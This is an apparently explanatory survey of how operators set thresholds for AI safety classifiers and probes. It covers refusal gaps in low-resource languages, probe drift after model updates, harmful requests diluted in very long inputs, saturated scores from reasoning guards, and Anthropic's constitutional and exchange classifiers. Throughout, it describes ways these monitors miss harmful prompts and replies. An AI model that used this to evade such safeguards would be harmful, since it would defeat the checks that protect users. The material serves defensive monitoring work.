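The harmfulness score of a prompt is h·v, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction. To choose the layer, the researchers removed the direction from one layer at a time and looked for the largest drop in refusals. At the best layer, Qwen refused almost no harmful prompts and the other two models refused fewer than 15%. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as tracking harm.

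The score separated harmful from harmless low-resource prompts, so these prompts did carry information about harm. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst cases, although no low-resource prompt had contributed to the direction. Several combinations of chatbot and language had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate.

In all three chatbots, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the chatbot usually refuses. Adding a multiple of v to Qwen's activations restored many refusals, but low-resource prompts needed a larger multiple than high-resource ones to reach their peak refusal rate.

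These results show that the chatbots have some information about harm. Aziz and colleagues go further and conclude that the refusal gaps reflect a failure to act on that information more than a lack of it. But the information may still be too weak for an operator who needs a low false-positive rate. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 gives a recall of only 19% at a 1% false-positive rate and 57% at 10%. Differences in topic may also account for part of the AUROC, because the harmless prompts come from a collection of ordinary instructions and the harmful ones from attack benchmarks.

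The refusals of harmless prompts support the same conclusion. They rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, or 6.5% without Yoruba, where they were unusually common. A uniform downward shift would have reduced them. The automatic judge tended to overcount refusals, which may explain some of the rise, but the chatbots probably also distinguish harmful from harmless prompts less well in low-resource languages.

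### Thresholds set per language

If the scores have mainly shifted, a few examples in the new language should be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues set a separate threshold for each low-resource language. They chose the value with the highest F1, which combines recall and precision, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

The thresholds from high-resource languages often fitted new languages poorly, especially for Qwen and Llama. Keeping the old direction and moving the threshold using one or two examples of each kind often improved F1 on new prompts. This usually worked better than using the same examples to calculate a new direction for the language, which is good evidence that the old direction still works in the new languages and that the threshold was a large part of the problem.

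They then built a stronger classifier that combines ten directions from the high-resource languages, and used it to steer each chatbot. The method adds the harmfulness direction to the chatbot's activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the label is harmless. The table shows the share of harmful prompts in low-resource languages that each chatbot refused.

| Chatbot | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource data only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language |
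|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 55% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 24% | 48% |

With the 64 examples, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7% on average. For Llama without examples in the language, a badly placed threshold led the classifier to label many harmful prompts harmless, and the method then removed the signal that might have led to a refusal. The 64 examples were also added to the classifier's training data, so some of the gain may come from retraining rather than the threshold.

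Many harmful prompts still got an answer. Aziz and colleagues sorted these prompts by the classifier's label, which shows whether the classifier or the steering failed.

| Chatbot | Harmful prompts still not refused | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful, but steering failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

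They conclude that a better threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's. The conclusion about Qwen is well supported. They added the direction to every prompt in a separate set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages, which is equivalent to setting the threshold so low that it flags everything. Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 68.1% to 71.5%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 62.4%.

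The conclusion about Gemma is more optimistic than the evidence supports. Its missed prompts scored below a threshold that had already been set with examples in their language. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also flag any harmless prompts with similar scores. Aziz and colleagues don't report how many there are, only that the unrefused prompts lie closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method corrected.

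Qwen's failures to refuse matter less if the operator blocks flagged prompts, because blocking does not depend on the chatbot refusing. With the same classifier, blocking would cut the share of harmful prompts that get an answer from 37% to roughly 12%. The number of harmless prompts blocked would depend on the classifier's false-positive rate, which cannot be calculated from the refusal figures.

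A handful of examples is also too few to set a strict threshold. Two harmless Khmer prompts can show roughly where harmless scores lie, but not the score that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. With 100 harmless prompts, that threshold still depends on the one or two highest scores, as it did with the 71 robot instructions. An operator would need several hundred harmless prompts in each language, though these are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

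Reusing a threshold from another language might save some of this work. Aziz and colleagues added examples from one low-resource language to the classifier's training data and tested it on the others. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 whether or not the languages matched. For Llama, it fell from 0.80 when they matched to 0.63 when they did not, and language family did not predict which pairs would work.

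### Probes kept through a model update

A probe reads a model's activations, so replacing the model changes the probe's input even if users send the same prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless ones. They then applied each probe and threshold unchanged to the model's successor.

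They ran 18 such tests on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first nine started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as a chatbot, and the successor was usually its chat version. The other nine covered later releases and training stages, almost all of chat models. The table shows six of the tests. The first two use a different set of prompts from the rest, so recall is comparable only within a row.

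| Update | False-positive rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Recall before | Recall after, old threshold | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
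| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74% | 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

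Recall rose in all ten tests where false positives at least doubled, so an operator in that position has more false flags to deal with but not more misses. By contrast, the probe's detection rate halved after the update from Mistral chat v0.1 to v0.2. The probe also raised fewer false alarms, so no complaints would have drawn attention to the drop.

A single case does not show how often updates cause misses. The direction of the shift also depends on which token positions the probe uses. The probes in the table average activations over the prompt's tokens. When Shire and Kim used only the last position before the reply, the false-positive rate fell by more than half in three of the nine later tests and doubled in none. These nine tests are closer to real deployments, since few operators would set a probe on a base model and then use it on a chatbot.

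Two numbers explain most of the change in false positives: the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If an update changes the mean from μ₀ to μ₁ and the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, a harmless prompt that used to score x should now score about

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

If the scores follow a bell curve, raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases a 1% false-positive rate to 3.4%. If the spread also grows by a quarter, the rate reaches 7.2%. Shire and Kim tested the formula, which uses the changes in both mean and spread, on 63 combinations of update and layer. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% when they used only the change in the mean. In the 22 combinations where the rate had moved appreciably, the full formula was accurate in 17 and the mean-only version in nine.

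The formula uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change in the rate but not forecast it. An operator can check whether the rate has changed by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this count detected 93.6% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on a drop in AUROC. The count also correctly identified 88.6% of the cases without such a change.

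Some kinds of training disturb a threshold more than others. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one version of a Mistral model on general instructions and another on safety data, with equal amounts of training. On a logarithmic scale, the probe's false-positive rate missed its target by more than five times as much after the safety training as after the general training. Shire and Kim think the safety training moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, but they have not shown that this was the cause. Each version comes from a single training run, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a safety update leaves safety probes unaffected.

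### A drifted threshold or lost detection

Counting false positives shows whether the threshold has drifted, but not whether the probe can still detect harm. To check detection, the operator must also compare recall on known harmful prompts at the old threshold and at one reset on harmless prompts scored by the new model.

Shire and Kim count detection as lost if recall falls by at least 10 percentage points at both the old threshold and the reset one. They wrote this rule for single categories of harm in an experiment with manipulated updates, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary updates. If recall falls at the old threshold but recovers at the reset one, the scores had shifted relative to the old threshold, and resetting it recovers the new misses. If recall stays low at both, the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough at the chosen false-positive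 rate. The operator then has to retrain the probe or accept more false positives.

In the first nine of the 18 tests, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. In seven of the nine, recall at the new threshold was close to or above its level before the update. Both exceptions came from Mistral's change from base to chat model.

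| Prompts used | Recall before the update | After, old threshold | After, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

The two-threshold rule detects no problem here because recall rose at the old threshold. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 4.5 and 8.7 percentage points. The gain at the old threshold hid this loss because it came with many false positives. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore also compare recall before the update with recall at the reset threshold. Recall at the old threshold only measures what the system currently catches.

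Shire and Kim do not report recall at a reset threshold for the Mistral chat update that halved detection. The AUROC fell by only 0.004, so the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before, and a reset would probably recover most of the loss. It might not recover all of it, because Mistral's change from base to chat model lowered the AUROC by the same amount on the same dataset, and that probe lost 8.7 points of recall even after a reset. A similar loss from the chat update would leave recall at about 65%, compared with 74% before the update and 37% after it at the old threshold.

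Other researchers have found larger drops in AUROC. According to Shire and Kim, Duan's benchmark of activation monitors shows a median drop of 0.037 after a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, four times the drop in their own fine-tuning tests. They also cite another group that reports average drops of 0.05 to 0.10. The studies differ in models, data and amount of training, and Shire and Kim cannot say which difference matters. AUROC may therefore be less stable with another model or update than it was in their 18 tests.

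The reset also depends on a clean benign pool. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If ten of the prompts are harmful and outscore all the harmless ones, they push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim planted ten such prompts, the reset probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ten labelling errors would rarely all score that high, but an operator should at least read the highest-scoring prompts in the pool before using it.

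Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier substitute for the pool. One method adjusts the threshold after the update so that the same share of traffic scores above it as before. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic in the meantime, the method raises the threshold as if the additional high scores came from drift. In Shire and Kim's tests, recall then fell to between 20% and 32%.

Even a clean pool can fail to reveal score changes on prompts unlike those it contains. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the main set of prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many prompts as before on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with harm-related words.

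### Short training texts, long inputs

A classifier can also miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts to train most of the probes and to choose the thresholds. For the long tests, they placed harmful requests before, after or among the contents of whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

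The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from many tokens into one score.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, running average | Highest value of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
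| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of the highest token scores from 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | Weighted average, with learned weights | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A simplified calculation shows why the plain average fails. Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful request adds 2 to the scores of 50 tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the request raises the average by 0.1, which is 3.2 times the standard deviation of averages for harmless texts of that length (0.032). This gives a recall of 80% at a 1% false-positive rate.

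In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same request stands out by only 0.1 standard deviations. Recall is 1.3% at a 1% false-positive rate and 12% at a 10% rate, barely above chance. The threshold is no longer the main problem, because the averages for harmful and harmless texts are almost identical. In general, the harmful signal shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text, but the random variation shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the length.

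Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes false positives, since each additional token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, the probe flags about 1% of texts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all texts with 900,000. Scoring a reply repeatedly has the same effect on a smaller scale. The rolling attention probe limits these false positives by averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum, so one odd token matters less.

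Either changing the design or training on long texts solved most of the problem. The attention probe has the same structure in both rows of the table, but its misses fell from 87.9% to 1.3% after training on long texts. The activations must therefore have contained the information, and the scoring function learned from short texts had failed to use it. Long-text training cost 22 times as much as short-text training, mainly because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory. The rolling attention probe achieved a similar result when trained only on short texts.

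It is less certain that a new threshold would have been enough, since Kramár and colleagues report long-text results at only one threshold per probe. For the linear probe, it is unlikely because of the dilution. The original attention probe flagged practically none of the long harmless prompts, so its threshold could have been lower without adding many false positives, and some of its misses may have been recoverable. MultiMax missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts, so a higher threshold for long texts might have removed many of the false positives without retraining. An operator with such a probe should try separate thresholds for short and long inputs before retraining it.

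Long inputs can also cause classifiers that read the text itself to miss attacks. Kramár and colleagues asked several language models to judge the same prompts. The smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones.

The new probe designs helped more with some kinds of change than with others. The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues studied only probes on inputs and left probes on model outputs to future work. A probe that averages over a long reply would dilute a short harmful passage in the same way, although few replies reach 900,000 tokens.

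## Reasoning guards whose scores leave no room for a threshold

When a new language or a longer text shifts a classifier's scores, the operator can usually find a better threshold. But some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and nearly all their scores then lie so close to 0 or 1 that the operator has few useful thresholds to choose from. Several studies that measured this tested guards on replies as well as requests.

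### From the word "unsafe" to a score

A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable word. In *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), the formula for a guard's score is

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two verdict words. The score depends only on their difference z, known as the log-odds. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

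*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets operators set a threshold on this probability. Karne set thresholds on Qwen3Guard's probabilities too, although *OpenGuardrails* claims that Qwen3Guard does not allow this because it outputs only text labels. That claim is true only for operators who see only the label.

A reasoning guard's score is the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" after processing the text and generating its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that a reply explains how to commit a crime, the next word is almost certain to be "unsafe". The score then mostly measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and no longer reflects any doubt about the text itself.

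*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) traced this change by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless request, this probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence because items that end as false positives must have high final scores. Better evidence is that the same model, with reasoning switched off, gave many more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including to the items it got wrong.

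### How much recall the extreme scores cost

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which takes a request, the reply and any image, and scores the reply without generating any text. The paper compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens per verdict. Both guards were trained on the same 123,093 examples, but ResponseGuard's training left out the written reasoning. On five public sets of text replies and one with images, their average F1 scores were close, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL. ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds.

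F1 measures performance at a single threshold, so it does not show what happens when the threshold moves. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na gives no matching figure for ResponseGuard, and the two guards build on different models, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by running one fine-tuned guard with and without it on nine sets of requests and replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall averaged 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. At the default threshold of 0.5, the guard with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Roughly three quarters of the harmful items it missed at the 1% rate were therefore ones it had labelled "unsafe" at the default threshold.

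The next table covers the five sets of replies, all with reasoning. The last column is this reference's own calculation. It gives the recall an operator would get by ignoring the scores and randomly keeping as many of the replies labelled "unsafe" as a 1% false-positive rate allows.

| Replies from | Harmless flagged, default threshold | Recall, default threshold | Recall at 1% | Recall at 1%, random selection |
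|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14.3% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 44.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 23.8% | 52.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 9.3% | 55.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| XSTest | 17.9% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The scores clearly beat random selection only on BeaverTails. Among the replies the guard labelled "unsafe", the highest scores therefore do very little to identify the ones that are really harmful. Some of the sets are small, and a few confident errors or wrong labels among the harmless replies could produce the two zeros.

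A somewhat lower threshold does not always help either. On XSTest, recall was still only 2.6% at a 5% false-positive rate, and it reached 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 17.9%.

### A threshold within 10⁻⁸ of the maximum

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy, shows the same saturation on requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is within 10⁻⁸ of 1, so close that numerical noise determines some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

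Lowering the threshold soon stopped helping. The chatbot refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The guard missed 112 of these at a 2% false-positive rate and 108 at 4.0%. It still missed 108 at 7.2%, although flagging an extra 3.2% of requests at random would have caught three or four more. The 4.0% and 7.2% rates fall short of the intended 5% and 10%, probably because many harmless prompts share the next lower score and flagging them all would have exceeded the limit.

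Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard missed fewer of these requests at the 1% rate than any other guard in the study. Extreme scores are the biggest problem when a guard confidently mislabels many harmless items. The harmless items in safety benchmarks often resemble harmful ones, whereas most WildChat prompts are ordinary conversation. If a guard labels less than 1% of an operator's harmless traffic "unsafe", its verdict alone meets a 1% limit, and the operator doesn't need a finer score.

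Rounding can make saturation worse. In the common 32-bit number format, the values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻⁸ as exactly 1. An operator can avoid this loss by storing the log-odds instead, which are about 18.4 for that score. But storing log-odds does not fix the ranking if reasoning has already made it worse. Chegini and colleagues plotted log-odds for another model and found that reasoning also gave extremely high values to more of the harmless items.

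### Calibrated probabilities and well-placed thresholds

The standard correction for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds z by a constant T before converting them into a probability. With T = 4, a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. These two scores are now further apart, but scaling preserves the order of all scores and any ties between them, so the ROC curve does not change.

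Temperature scaling is meant to make scores usable as probabilities. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups items by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Scaling with a single temperature reduced this error for ResponseGuard from 4.3% to 1.5% but did not change its recall at any false-positive rate.

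*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Contextual calibration worked best for most guards on requests, while temperature scaling helped more on replies. In their standard forms, contextual and batch calibration add a constant to the log-odds. Contextual calibration bases the constant on the guard's answer to an empty input, and batch calibration bases it on the guard's average answer over a batch. Adding the constant can change which items pass a fixed threshold of 0.5, but it keeps the scores within a batch in the same order, so moving the threshold would have the same effect.

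Good calibration is little evidence that a usable threshold exists. A classifier that gives every item the same score, equal to the share of harmful items, is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its harmful items from its harmless ones. A guard that scores every item 0 or 1 and is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of 5%, close to ResponseGuard's original 4.3%.

Calibration also depends on how common harm is. If a score of 0.9 correctly indicates a 90% probability of harm on a test set where half the items are harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 0.9% in a service where one item in 1,000 is harmful. An operator who sets the threshold on a benign pool does not need to know the prevalence.

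### Misses that the guard had labelled correctly

When a reasoning guard labels a harmful item "unsafe" but scores it below every acceptable threshold, the item is a structural miss. Catching most of the structural misses described earlier required retraining the classifier, but here Chegini and colleagues almost tripled recall at the 1% rate by switching off the reasoning. The guard must therefore have had information about many of these items that its score after reasoning did not reflect.

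At the default threshold, the guard with reasoning still labelled about 23% of harmful items "safe". These misses are harder to interpret, because a score near 0 could mean either that the guard had no information about the harm or that its reasoning discounted a weak signal.

Switching off the reasoning may also reduce accuracy. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold by up to 11.1% in their fine-tuned models. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), an earlier study of text guards, found no such benefit, with an F1 of 81.4 whether the same base model was trained with or without written reasoning. The results may differ because Na trained the second guard to give verdicts directly, whereas Chegini and colleagues switched off reasoning in a guard that had learned from reasoned examples. In Na's study too, a guard without reasoning kept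 far more recall at a strict false-positive rate than one with reasoning.

### Restoring a graded score

Averaging the verdicts of several runs gives intermediate scores only if the runs disagree. If a guard labels an item "unsafe" with probability q, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). When Na repeated the reasoning guard's runs, two runs disagreed on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Since two runs disagree at least 18% of the time when q is between 10% and 90%, at most 14% of the texts can be in that range. Averaging would leave the rest with scores near 0 or 1.

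The robot study by Karne and Balaji shows that repeated runs can recover little. They ran gpt-oss-safeguard three times on 51 instructions with implied harm, using a policy modelled on Llama Guard's. One run flagged one instruction, and the other 50 were never flagged, so no vote threshold could catch more than one. For bluntly stated harm, 45 instructions got at least two flags and 47 got at least one. Acting on a single flag would therefore have caught two more without flagging any harmless controls.

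An operator can also prompt the guard to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared this number with the usual score, using QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, as the guard. The table gives average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

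On three of the five sets of replies, the model's stated confidence caught none of the harmful ones, with or without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model using only a few distinct values, which leaves large groups of items tied. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better. With reasoning on, this raised recall on one set of requests from 21.5% to 40.1%. But across the datasets, the model still did better without reasoning.

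If the guard gives a rating, the operator can average all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. This keeps more of the gradation. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which studies language models as judges in general, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The average also worked better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, which suggests that reasoning removes gradation from ratings too.

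Ding and colleagues instead trained a guard to reason and then give a risk score from 0 to 100. A stronger language model set the target scores using a written rubric, and the training reward fell in proportion to the gap between the guard's score and the target. On their test with strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, the new guard was more accurate and more consistent than guards trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests, for example, varied by 19.2% between definitions, even with a separate threshold for each. A reasoning guard can therefore learn a useful graded score, but F1 does not measure how much recall it would keep at a 1% false-positive rate.

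Another option is to run the guard both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Chegini and colleagues tested this on detecting false statements in answers about supplied documents, not on harmful content. On one set of questions about COVID-19, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged score. Reasoning helped here because the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the correct answers at its default threshold, so there were few confident errors for a stricter threshold to exclude.

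Operators can also use a guard without reasoning to decide which replies need a closer look. When Na set aside the half of the items that ResponseGuard was least certain about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na suggests passing the uncertain items to a reasoning guard or a person, but did not test the combined system. The system's overall false-positive rate would depend on how many harmless items the first guard passes on and how many of those the second labels "unsafe". In this system, the reasoning guard would only need to give a verdict, and the operator could adjust the threshold on the first guard's score.

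## Output classifiers that read a reply without the request

Unlike a reasoning guard, an output classifier that reads only the reply may not receive the text that shows the harm, because some replies are recognisable as harmful only when read with the request. Anthropic first built a system whose output classifier read replies alone, then built one that reads the request and reply together.

### Separate classifiers for requests and replies

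*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first system, which was meant to stop chatbots from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the request, another read the reply, and either could stop the exchange.

The training data came from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. They also added harmless texts from other sources to limit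 false positives.

The output classifier gave a new score after every token of the reply, predicting from the text so far whether the whole reply would be harmful. If a score passed the threshold, the system stopped the reply. Users may see harmful text before the system stops a reply, so Sharma and colleagues checked what would have been visible. Among 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, and in 117 cases the visible part was already harmful.

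A classifier that reads only replies can still stop many attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on a sample of prompts from red-teamers, people invited to look for ways around the safeguards. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against the chatbot alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that still succeeded with the input classifier in place.

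That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, so it was far too strict to use. An improved version refused about 1.7% and let through an even smaller share of the same attacks. The red-teamers had not aimed their attacks at the improved version, so it may look better than it is. But raising the threshold alone would have reduced refusals and let more attacks through, so most of the improvement must have come from better scores.

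### Two thresholds set together

Like stacked monitors, two classifiers that can each refuse an exchange combine their false positives. For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues therefore chose both thresholds together. They tried many combinations and kept the one that detected the most jailbreak attempts while the whole system stayed within three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the chatbot without classifiers
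- on single WildChat requests, a false-positive rate of at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, at most 5 points more false positives than without classifiers

A joint search over the input and output thresholds lowers whichever one adds more detection for the same increase in false positives. If 0.1 points of extra false positives would add one point of detection through the output threshold but five through the input threshold, the search would lower the input threshold. This can partly make up for replies that the output classifier cannot judge, provided that their requests look suspicious. The developers evidently anticipated this problem, because they also trained the input classifier to block requests designed to produce replies that nobody could understand without the request.

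On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

### A hundred identical replies

Suppose 100 users receive the reply "Yes, that is the right order." Ninety-five of them had asked about recipes, homework or flat-pack furniture, and the other five were in exchanges that the operator's policy counts as harmful. A classifier that sees only the reply gives all 100 copies the same score, so it must flag all of them or none.

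| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above the shared score | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Below the shared score | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 |

If the service sends 100,000 harmless replies and the operator tolerates a 0.1% false-positive rate, flagging this one sentence catches five harmful replies but uses up 95 of the 100 permitted false flags. At a tolerance of 0.05%, only 50 false flags are permitted, so the operator cannot flag the sentence. Flagging a random half of the 100 replies would catch 2.5 harmful ones on average and flag 47.5 harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

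Retraining cannot improve on this, because the harmful and harmless replies in this group have identical distributions. To tell them apart, the classifier must also read the request.

Long replies are rarely identical, and detailed dangerous instructions are usually recognizable as harmful without the request. How much context matters therefore depends on how many harmful replies resemble the five in the example. Research on human-written comments offers a rough comparison. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked annotators to label comments from Wikipedia discussions with and without the previous comment and the discussion title. In one experiment, 5% of the comments received the opposite label when annotators did not see this context.

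Even so, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context improved the classifiers they tested. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) attributes this to how rarely a comment's label depends on context. The same could happen with chatbot replies. If 5% of harmful replies can be recognized as harmful only with the request, using context perfectly would add at most five percentage points to recall, which a small or noisy benchmark could easily hide. A developer who wants to measure the benefit needs a test set with many such replies.

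### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing of Anthropic's first system revealed harmful replies that looked harmless without their requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the request first and then the reply in batches, with the request still included as input. They used their existing input classifier for this, giving it the reply as well, without training it specially for the task.

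The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, the developers built the two-stage cascade mentioned earlier, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. In the final "production-grade" system, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier as the first stage.

The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is relative to the first system, which the developers rebuilt for the comparison.

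| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

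The rate per thousand queries is not a miss rate, because one missed reply does not count as a vulnerability and a red-teamer may send hundreds of queries while developing a single attack.

At each token, the probe calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations from all layers. The chatbot has already processed the request when it writes a reply, so these activations can carry information about both. The probe gets this context with little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

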